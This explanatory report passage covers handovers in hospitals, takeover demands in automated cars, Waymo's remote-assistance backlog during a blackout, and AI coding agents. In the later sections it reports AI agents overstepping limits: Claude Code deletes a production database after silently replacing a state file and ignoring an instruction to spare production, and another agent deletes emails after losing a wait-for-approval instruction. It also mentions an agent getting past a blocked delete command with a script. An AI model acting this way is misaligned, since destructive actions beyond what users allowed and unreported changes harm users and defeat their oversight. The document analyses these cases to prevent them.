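A German trial came closer to testing a format by itself. Doctors in seven intensive care wards received tablets with an extended SBAR checklist and brief instructions. In the comparison periods, they had the same tablets with a checklist on matters such as vaccinations and insurance, so that any effect of having a new device and being in a study would appear in both periods. Among 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and readmission to intensive care did not differ significantly, although patients' organs were working somewhat better in the first 24 hours under the SBAR checklist. The trial was a pilot, and its main outcomes were again crude.

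Staff also have to use the format for it to help. In a second review that AHRQ cites, SBAR training greatly improved how closely people followed the format in classrooms, but the improvements on real wards were small to moderate. *Large-scale implementation of the I-PASS handover system at an academic medical centre* (Shahian, McEachern and Rossi, 2017) found that medical and children's wards used I-PASS more consistently than surgical ones, where staff thought it suited stable patients less well. A fixed format can even lead staff to leave out information, because some start to pass on only the items it lists. The form at Buncefield had the same weakness, since it had fields for only one of the three pipelines.

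### What is a handover for?

Most of these studies score a handover by how many of the required items it contains. Patterson and Wears (2010), in *Patient handoffs*, argue that such a score covers only one of its purposes. From about 400 articles, they identified seven ways of understanding what a handover does:

- It transmits information.
- It points out how a patient differs from the usual story, for example by an allergy to the standard antibiotic.
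- It gives a second person the chance to find mistaken assumptions.
- It transfers responsibility and authority.
- It is a social exchange between two people.
- It changes one member of a larger network of specialists, some of whom stay on duty.
- It maintains a group's norms about acceptable behavior.

Each purpose calls for a different improvement and a different measure. A doctor could tick every box on a form and still bury an allergy among twenty normal findings, or leave it unclear who must call the family. But two colleagues who have both looked after a patient all week may need only a few words. Patterson and Wears take the variety of measures as a sign that researchers don't agree on the main purpose of a handover, and they could not recommend any standard measure. *Shift-to-Shift Handoff Research*, which cites them, adds that no study of handoff training had yet measured results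 for patients.

The I-PASS studies measured preventable harm to patients. If that harm falls, a hospital has reason to keep the programme, even if no one can define a good handover. Counting harm also covers several purposes of a handover at once, since a patient can suffer from an unnoticed allergy, a mistaken assumption or confusion about who is responsible.

But the reply is only as strong as the before-and-after evidence behind it, and it answers only part of the objection. A hospital's error rate doesn't show whether tonight's message about the girl with asthma is good enough, or how much better the doctors could have done with the best available information, which is the comparison that context sufficiency requires. The nine hospitals still had 18.8 errors per 100 admissions after the programme, and the study can't show how many of these a perfect handover would have prevented.

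### Reading back and restating

In the last part of I-PASS, called synthesis, the receiver restates the main points in his own words so that the sender can check his understanding. Suppose the night doctor says he will call intensive care if the girl needs oxygen again. The day doctor can correct him at once, because the condition for calling was how often she needs her inhaler. In a read-back, the receiver instead repeats the message word for word, as pilots do with a controller's instructions. This would catch a misheard number, but he could repeat the whole message correctly without understanding it, which is harder to do when he has to restate it.

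Neither method reliably exposes what the sender left out. If the day doctor forgets to mention that the girl is allergic to penicillin, the night doctor can still give an accurate synthesis of what he was told. He would find the omission only if the summary made him think of a question, which is why I-PASS includes a chance to ask questions at this point.

Both methods also need two people who can talk to each other. Shahian and colleagues found that handoffs in which the two doctors never met or spoke were an obstacle to using I-PASS consistently. Any note that someone reads later, including one drafted by a language model, has the same problem unless the reader can send a restatement back to somebody who knows the case.

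There is little evidence for either method alone. In the 32 hospitals, the share of handovers with a very good or excellent synthesis rose from 31 to 83 percent, but all the other parts improved at the same time. The German checklist combined a read-back with other items. NASA's experiment offers a reason for doubt, because recordings, which allow no read-back, worked nearly as well as conversation. But nobody had taught the participants to restate what they heard, and Parke and colleagues suggest that such training might have improved the face-to-face handovers.

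## Automated cars asking a person to take over

In what engineers call conditional automation, a car drives itself within certain limits. The person in the driver's seat may do other things but must take control when the car reaches one of those limits. On a motorway, the driver has a few seconds to take over and may have been watching a film until then. By comparison, two doctors handing over a patient can spend two and a half minutes on the case, and one can restate it to the other.

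Few handoffs have legal rules as detailed as those for automated cars. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without further input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. A revision in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

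### What Regulation 157 requires

The car must issue a "transition demand" whenever it needs the driver to take over. Before a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For a system fault or an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem.

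| Time after the demand starts | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, turns off films and other activities on its screens, and keeps driving |
| After 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and includes one that the driver can feel |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, turns on the hazard lights and begins to stop |
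| Once it has stopped | Switches the system off and stays where it is until someone drives it away |

If the car can change lanes, it should stop in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop without waiting ten seconds for the person to take over.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 meters in ten seconds and needs another 160 or so to stop at the gentle braking rate the regulation prescribes. If it keeps its speed until it starts braking, it must issue the demand at least 520 meters before the exit. But at that speed its sensors only have to reach 150 meters ahead, about four seconds of travel. If a lorry drops its load at that distance, the driver can't have ten seconds to respond. The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for handling sudden dangers. When a collision is imminent, the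 car has to brake as hard as necessary or, if appropriate, swerve, whether or not the driver has responded.

The car must also keep checking that the driver is able to take over. It issues a demand if she unfastens her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second. It also needs at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that she is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. Without them it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues a demand. Under these rules, the car could drive on for up to 55 seconds after the driver lost consciousness before it began to stop.

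A driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while she holds the wheel. During a takeover demand, she can also do so by taking hold of the wheel and looking at the road or the mirrors. This confirms that she is looking in a useful direction, but she may not yet have noticed a motorcycle beside her or understood why she has to take over.

The car doesn't have to explain why it is asking the driver to take over. If the system has a fault, the car must indicate it with at least a light. If the cause is roadworks or a missing lane marking, the picture of hands and a wheel is enough, and explanatory text is optional. But the car must store the type of reason, such as "unplanned event" or "driver unavailability", for anyone who later examines its data. Unlike the autopilot of Air France 447, the car normally keeps driving while the driver works out what is happening.

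Newer rules may replace these fixed times for some cars. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that governments voted on two identical sets because the United States, Canada and China don't belong to the older of two agreements on vehicle standards. The version under the older agreement, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. To stop it, more than a fifth of the parties would have to object within the six months allowed by a notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026).

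The new rules also cover cars that need a person as a fallback. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vendor of vehicle security software, explains that such a car must verify that the person is ready before transferring control, and bring itself to a safe state if the person doesn't respond. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as having no numerical performance requirements. Manufacturers would instead submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) records a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157. A carmaker could then have to justify the time it gives drivers to take over, rather than meet a ten-second minimum.

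### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers have mostly studied this handoff by measuring takeover time, from the car's demand to take over, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies supplied 520 average times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

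For cars with conditional or higher automation, the mean time was 2.80 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.47 seconds between group averages. Individual drivers vary more than that. Drivers also tended to differ more within groups that had longer average times.

Comparisons within the same study show what makes drivers slower or faster.

| Difference between the two groups | Change in average takeover time |
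|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Able to anticipate the demand | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| A sound, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each rest on five or fewer studies. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found the opposite result for traffic, with shorter take-over times in heavier traffic.

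Practice is a reason to treat the overall average with caution. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under several conditions, so many participants had just practised. A driver whose car hasn't issued a demand for months may well be slower. Results from real cars differ too. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), Liang, Calvert and van Lint calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from reports of 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles.

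### Why a fast takeover may still be a bad one

Drivers get their hands back on the wheel before they understand the traffic. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time people needed to become physically ready hardly changed across situations, possibly because the movement is largely a reflex. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had seven seconds before they reached an obstacle intervened after 2.89 seconds on average, but their situation awareness was still low.

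Takeover time can also stay the same when the quality of the takeover changes. In a study by Huang and Pitts, drivers took over in 1.75 seconds when they had four seconds available and in 1.79 seconds when they had seven, but the researchers still recommended seven. Wu and colleagues tested several intervals in 2024 and recommended fifteen seconds, although drivers took 3.08 seconds to take over with fifteen available and 2.98 with seven.

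A very short takeover time can even be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers under time pressure or mental strain responded fast but dangerously, braking or steering sharply. Drivers who have more time often use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, which lengthens the takeover and probably makes it safer. The flying copilot of Air France 447 reacted quickly but dangerously, taking the controls at once and then pulling the nose up.

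Liang and colleagues used ten experiments to estimate how much time drivers need beyond the takeover. The drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the researchers recommended giving them 6 seconds more, or 8.65 in total. That is a little below the ten seconds in Regulation 157. But in eight of the ten experiments, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest one tested, so drivers might have done better with even more time. An average also doesn't show the drivers most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and they decline to derive a generally safe time from their data.

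Simply lengthening the warning can create another problem, because drivers may mistake a very early demand for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues would prefer the car to predict how long a particular driver needs in the current traffic and add a margin. They describe this approach as promising but say it still needs testing. The car would have to make the prediction before issuing the demand.

### Would it help to know the reason?

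Suppose the car reaches roadworks that close the left lane. If it shows only a picture of hands and a wheel, the driver takes the wheel and then has to find out what is wrong. If a voice adds "left lane closed ahead", she can start looking for a gap on the right. She might grasp the wheel equally fast in both cases. A study that measured only takeover time would then show no benefit from the explanation, even if it made the lane change much safer.

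The closest results in the meta-analysis fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover demands indicating where the hazard was did not shorten the average takeover time, but they think such demands could still improve drivers' awareness and the quality of the takeover. The hazard's location is only part of the reason for a takeover, so these results don't show how much a full explanation would help. To find out, researchers would have to compare what drivers do in the seconds after they take control, such as how hard they brake and how close they come to other vehicles.

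The form of the explanation probably also matters. At 130 km/h, a driver who reads a message for two seconds travels 72 meters with her eyes off the road. A short spoken explanation would let her keep her eyes on the road, but she would have to understand it while trying to make sense of the traffic.

### Asking someone who isn't in the car

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over. When a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, meets an unusual situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant receives live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a 3D map of what its sensors detect, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. The car waits for the assistant's answer before it proceeds.

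This gives the receiver more information than a picture of hands and a wheel. The car can also stand still while she thinks, so in principle she has time to watch the recording twice. But she sees only what the cameras capture and the connection delivers. She also has other cars to help, because a robotaxi company shares its assistants among the whole fleet. Under Regulation 157, by contrast, each car has its own receiver on board and checks every few seconds that she is available.

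### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), which also describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) reported in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that cars stalled in intersections and blocked main roads, and that at least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles.

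The cars were designed to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still ask for confirmation that it is making the safest choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars on the road. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

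Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the delays, and TechYes could not find out how many assistants were on duty. An invented example shows how such a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day they get 10 a minute, and most of them are free. During a power cut they get 60 a minute, and the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a question will wait in the road for five minutes before an assistant looks at it.

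This can happen even if nothing is wrong with the messages. Each assistant may see clearly that the lights are out and the intersection is free, and give the right answer in 30 seconds, but the car at the back of the queue still has to wait because no assistant is free. Its message can therefore meet the definition of context sufficiency, which compares one message with a better one for the same receiver, even though the handoff fails. Better messages would help only if they made the answers quicker. If the assistants needed 15 seconds instead of 30, they could answer 80 questions a minute and no lasting queue would form.

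Staffing that is ample on ordinary days can fail like this when many cars need help for the same reason. Usually the requests are independent, with one car needing help to pass a delivery van and another, an hour later, needing help with a closed street. The power cut prompted the same question from cars all over the city within a short time. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car that needs help, but it was much more harmful during the power cut because hundreds of cars were using streets where traffic was already jammed.

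Another possible cause is that some assistants received poor pictures or none, which would be a fault in the message itself. TechYes points out that sending video takes bandwidth, which may be scarce in a large power cut. Waymo attributes the delays to the spike in requests. Smart Cities Dive also reports that the requests overwhelmed Waymo's ability to respond, but it relies on the company's own statement. Nobody outside Waymo has the data to say how much each cause contributed.

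Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that a car at a dark signal can act "more decisively". One message to every car can replace many separate requests that would get the same answer. But assistants no longer check some of the crossings they would have checked before, so the change is safe only if the cars handle those intersections well on their own.

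## A production database deleted after a missing file: handing work to an agent

Waymo's cars asked for more confirmations than people could give, but an AI agent can also do damage by asking for too few. On the evening of February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to migrate a website. By about 11 p.m. the agent had deleted the live database behind his courses, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

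Grigorev described the evening in his newsletter, alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* The two accounts differ in small details. Both are his, so what information the agent had is partly inferred from its messages and actions.

### From a missing file to a deleted database

The website belonged to a new project, and Grigorev wanted to move it to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where his course platform already ran. He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources, such as databases and networks, to match a written description. Terraform determines which changes to make by comparing the description with its state file, a record of the resources it manages, so it treats any resource missing from that file as nonexistent.

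The agent advised him to keep the new site in a separate Terraform project. He decided against it, because sharing the existing network would save 5 to 10 dollars a month. From then on, a command meant for the new site could also affect the courses.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, though he thought it was in online storage. At about 10 p.m. the agent ran Terraform, which found no record of the platform and began building everything from scratch. In the interview, he recalls seeing a list of a hundred resources when he expected five or six. The agent was already creating them because he had turned off the permission prompt for each command. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. The agent answered that Terraform was acting as if nothing existed.

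The account now contained duplicates alongside the live production system. Grigorev told the agent to identify the new resources and delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he went to the old computer, packed the Terraform folder into an archive and copied it across. He thought the cleanup was finished and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old ones.

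The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it would stop deleting resources individually and run "terraform destroy" instead, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". That command deletes everything listed in the state file. The agent's plan sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it run the command.

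| Step | What Grigorev knew | What the agent knew | A question that would have exposed the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one Terraform setup | His live courses depended on it | A separate project would be safer | What is the worst that one wrong command could do here? |
| Creating the resources | The platform already existed; he thought its state file was online | Terraform had no record of any platform | Where is the state file for the existing platform? |
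| Deleting the duplicates | The courses must survive | What AWS listed, and which commands it had run itself | Which resources will you delete, and how do you know that each one is new? |
| Supplying the archive | It described the live platform | The deletion was still under way | Have you finished, and what will you do with this file? |
| Running the destroy command | Only duplicates should go | It had replaced the state file | What exactly is on the list that this command will delete? |

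Without the archive, the destroy command would probably have been harmless, because the state file would have listed only the duplicates. Grigorev's reason for allowing the command had been sound a few minutes earlier, before he supplied the archive. He meant it to make the cleanup safer, but it changed what the command would delete.

He expected to restore the database from AWS's nightly backups, but those had disappeared too. He upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10 percent to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he couldn't see in his own account. About a day after the deletion, they restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

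### Missing context, too much permission or too little review

The agent would not have created the duplicates if the state file had been online. Missing context explains the deletion less well. When the agent ran the destroy command, it had the instruction to spare production, and Grigorev doesn't suggest that it had lost this in a summary. It also had the file that listed the database. By then Grigorev was the one who lacked context, because the agent had not told him that it had replaced the state file. That omission from the agent's message mattered most, even though Grigorev was the one handing over the work.

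Grigorev considers permissions more important. In the Rootly interview he blames the process that let Claude reach production, rather than Claude itself. If the new site had been in a separate project with its own credentials, the same misunderstanding could have destroyed only that site. He has less faith in blocking particular commands. He had read a post about another agent that was barred from using a delete command and wrote a small Python program to do the deletion instead.

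In his alexeyondata post, he also calls the incident "my fault" because he had delegated the review of Terraform's plans, which removed the last layer of safety. Many users review little of what an agent does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention, and some turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The software vendor Hyrax reports on its blog that in a test by Anthropic, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (about 14 percent), while an automatic classifier caught 89 percent. Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison.

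Grigorev saw the command "terraform destroy" and had a reason to think it was safe, so reading it more closely might not have saved the database. He needed to see the list of resources it would destroy. Terraform normally displays that list and waits for someone to type "yes", but his timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, an option that skips this step.

Of the three explanations, excess permission is the most useful for preventing a repeat, because separate access would have protected the courses even if the agent had misread the file and Grigorev had approved the command. His safeguards deal with all three:

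- He moved the state file to online storage, so that it no longer depends on one computer.
- He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and put the new site in a Terraform project of its own.
- He stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself.
- He set up backups that don't disappear with the database, and a nightly job that restores one and checks that it can be read.

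He kept everything in one AWS account, though, because he works alone and thought that separate accounts would be too much trouble.

### How often agents ask

A person can't always prevent such a gap by writing a better specification. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that users may omit information because they don't recognize its value. Grigorev could not have told the agent where the state file was, because he was wrong about where it was. The agent would have had to notice the gap. Researchers measure how often agents notice missing information by removing details from a complete task and recording whether the agent asks, guesses or stops.

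*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to Grigorev's case. The researchers built 69 tasks from routine software maintenance, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. Some versions named the target exactly, while others used phrases like "the old one" that fitted several objects. The agents could act without confirmation, as on Grigorev's computer. When they acted on an exact target, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 percent of runs. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 8.6 percent. Across all runs, agents changed the wrong object or went further than necessary 27 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the agent.

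The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have spread through a shared or live system (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5 percent). The models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may be more careful. Ji and colleagues advise users to name the exact resource, because agents recover more easily from a vaguely worded intention than from a vague target.

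Three other experiments measured agents' question-asking in coding, office and computer tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened 500 reports of software faults by removing error messages and other details. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed goals, constraints, inputs or background from 285 versions of office, tool-use and coding tasks. *PersonaCUABench* tests newer models that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits.

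| Experiment | How often agents asked when details were missing |
|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Almost never unless told that they could; with the strongest encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 asked in 82% of cases and Qwen 3 Coder in none |
| Pu and colleagues | From 0% (Gemini 3 Flash on coding) to 97% (GPT-5.2 on tool use) |
| Ji and colleagues | From 1.7% to 44.5% of all runs, including those with exact instructions |
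| *PersonaCUABench* (2026) | On information tasks, where most omissions occurred, 23.0% for GPT-6 Astra, 11.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and at most 5% for the others |

These rates can differ between studies of the same model. On office tasks from the same simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked in 87 percent of Pu and colleagues' trials but in 52 percent of sessions in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79 percent of Pu and colleagues' trials and 23 percent of Gulati, Gupta and colleagues' sessions. The two studies used different selections of tasks.

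The harness, the software that assembles the model's context and runs its tools, also affects how often an agent asks when its instructions are incomplete. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, over 20,160 runs. Agents in one harness asked in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three.

Huang and colleagues also found missing constraints especially easy to overlook. When the instructions left out the goal, agents completed only 13.8 percent of tasks, so the user would usually see that something was wrong. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents completed 77.5 percent, slightly more than with full instructions, but every completed run broke a rule the user had intended. The tasks included tools that made these rules easy to break, so violations may be less common in ordinary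 work. The researchers advise users to say first what the agent may do and which data it may use, then the result they want, then where the inputs are.

Grigorev had stated his most important constraint, to leave production alone. The agent still ran a command that violated it, so stating the limits does not remove the need to check what a command will do.

### What asking gains

In Pu and colleagues' tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task at least once in three attempts. With details removed, it solved 47 percent, or 78 percent when it could ask a simulated user questions. These figures exaggerate the effect on everyday work, since the researchers kept only tasks the model could already solve and chose half of the altered versions because agents had always failed them. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study, which forced models to ask questions, success on the shortened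 reports rose by up to 74 percent compared with no interaction.

The gain is smaller when an agent has to notice missing information during the work and decide whether to ask for it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 tasks. On database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent with full information and 39.3 percent when it had to ask for what was missing. On programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1 to 9.4 percent, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67.3 to 1.3 percent. The test is strict, because a task counted as solved only if the agent resolved every gap.

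Asking every question at the start would not have solved these tasks. On database queries, Claude's questions covered 11 percent of the gaps when it could only read the request, and 61 percent when it could also explore the database. Grigorev's missing state file was a similar gap, because it became apparent only when Terraform listed what it was going to create.

An answer can also come too late. Gulati and colleagues prevented agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information at set points in the work. In tool-use tasks without a clear goal, agents succeeded 78 percent of the time if they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50 percent at three tenths, and 39 percent at seven tenths, which is no better than the 40 percent for agents that never learned it. Learning a missing input, such as which file to use, still helped somewhat until about halfway through. Delay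 did less harm in programming tasks, where agents that learned the goal nine tenths of the way through still succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those that never learned it. The researchers warn in their abstract that information after the midpoint is worse than none, but only some of their results support this.

Grigorev's agent also received the archive late, after it had begun deleting things. Gulati and colleagues counted successes rather than damage, so their results don't cover information that makes a later command dangerous.

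### Answering when the context is insufficient

Question-answering researchers had already distinguished a lack of information from a failure to use it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that look up text and give it to a language model along with a question. It calls the context sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the text says that he lives in Paris. That text is insufficient because he could live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

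The researchers had a language model sort questions by this definition, and it agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult examples. When the context was insufficient, the models they tested often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Supplying any text made them less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without text and 52 percent with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100 to 18.6 percent. These models are two years old, but newer agents in the coding and office experiments also went ahead when they should have asked.

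Joren and colleagues' definition is narrower than the context sufficiency of a handoff because it leaves out the receiver. It also counts a text as sufficient even if the answer in it is wrong. The state file from the archive gave a complete, definite list of resources, so by their definition it was sufficient for the question "What does Terraform manage here?", even though it was the wrong list for deleting duplicates.

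### The cost of too many questions

An agent that stopped at every gap would be of little use. The models in Joren and colleagues' study answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly with insufficient context, sometimes because they had learned the answer in training and sometimes by a lucky guess. A rule that they must always decline in such cases would have prevented those correct answers.

Questions also take up the user's time, and many are unnecessary. Of 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24 percent were about something the user had left out, 53 percent were about something the user had already said, and the rest were irrelevant. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, warns that unnecessary questions can also fill the agent's context with material it can't use. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine the share of gaps that an agent's questions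 resolve and the share of its questions that are relevant into one score. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, scores 14.5 percent.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the agent's next command would hit the wrong system, L the loss if it does, q the chance that asking the user prevents it, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking pays when

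p × L × q > c

Suppose that p is one in a thousand, L is $50,000 and c is $5. Hyrax reports that people in Anthropic's test blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. With q at 17 percent, a question is worth $8.50 and the agent should ask. At 5 percent, it is worth $2.50, which is less than the interruption costs. If the prompts themselves make people less careful, every needless question makes later ones less useful.

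This is a strong argument against asking about everything, but it supports asking before a command like "terraform destroy", where L is very large. A question that lists what the command will delete should also have a higher q than a request only for permission to run it. The agents in Ji and colleagues' experiment were almost as ready to act when a mistake could spread as when it could not.

Users can influence when agents ask. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it, ready to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Asking raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so it kept about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions. In *PersonaCUABench*,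 agents checked with the user in 78 percent of cases when the user had asked to review an action first, and in 16 percent when the user had told them to act.

In real use, Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Developers can also train models to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalized it for irrelevant ones. The model then solved more tasks, and training it on database queries also improved its questions in programming. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask only when the answer is likely to be worth it. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95 percent of all cases, vague or clear.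 But it decided before it answered, whereas Grigorev's agent needed to ask in the middle of a job, after a new file had changed what its next command would do.

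## Instructions lost on the way: a deleted inbox and experiments on constraints

Grigorev's agent apparently still had his instruction to spare production when it deleted his database. A few days earlier, another agent had deleted emails after losing an instruction to wait, according to its user, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took messages from her phone. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

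This had worked well on what Yue called her toy inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2026). A screenshot shows the agent deleting mail in bulk, and a comment in one command reads "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a keep list. The agent therefore still had a goal and some of the task state, but it was no longer waiting for approval.

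The toy inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction. If so, the trial showed that the agent obeyed an instruction it could see, but not that the instruction would survive compaction in a longer job.

The account depends on Yue's own posts. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, puts the losses at hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suggested a rival explanation, that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something.

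### Recreating the inbox

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause such deletions. They gave an agent 460 emails, tools for reading and deleting them, and an instruction much like Yue's. The software compacted the agent's record once, when it passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A scripted user then told the agent to continue, with phrases such as "Keep going", but never authorized a deletion.

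The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 continuations. It did so in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the instruction (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where the instruction had survived (8 percent). The 100 continuations started from only 20 compacted conversations, so they provide less evidence than 100 separate trials would. They show that compaction can cause such deletions, but not that it caused Yue's.

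A model might also stop following a rule because the conversation is long, even without compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) distinguished this explanation from compaction, using rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders. The model GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in an uncompacted record of 5,900 tokens, but it did so in 60 percent of cases when given a summary that omitted the rule. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped.

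Chen also found that the model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that read it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 percent of cases after reading its own summaries and in 53 percent after reading DeepSeek's. Across seven models, compaction raised violations from 0 to 30 percent. Chen deliberately set tight word limits on the summaries. In a separate test, violations rose from 7 to 28 percent as the limit fell from 300 words to 15.

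A summary can easily lose an instruction like Yue's because the task still makes sense without it. Compaction is usually meant to preserve the objective, progress and next steps, and "wait for approval" is none of these. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

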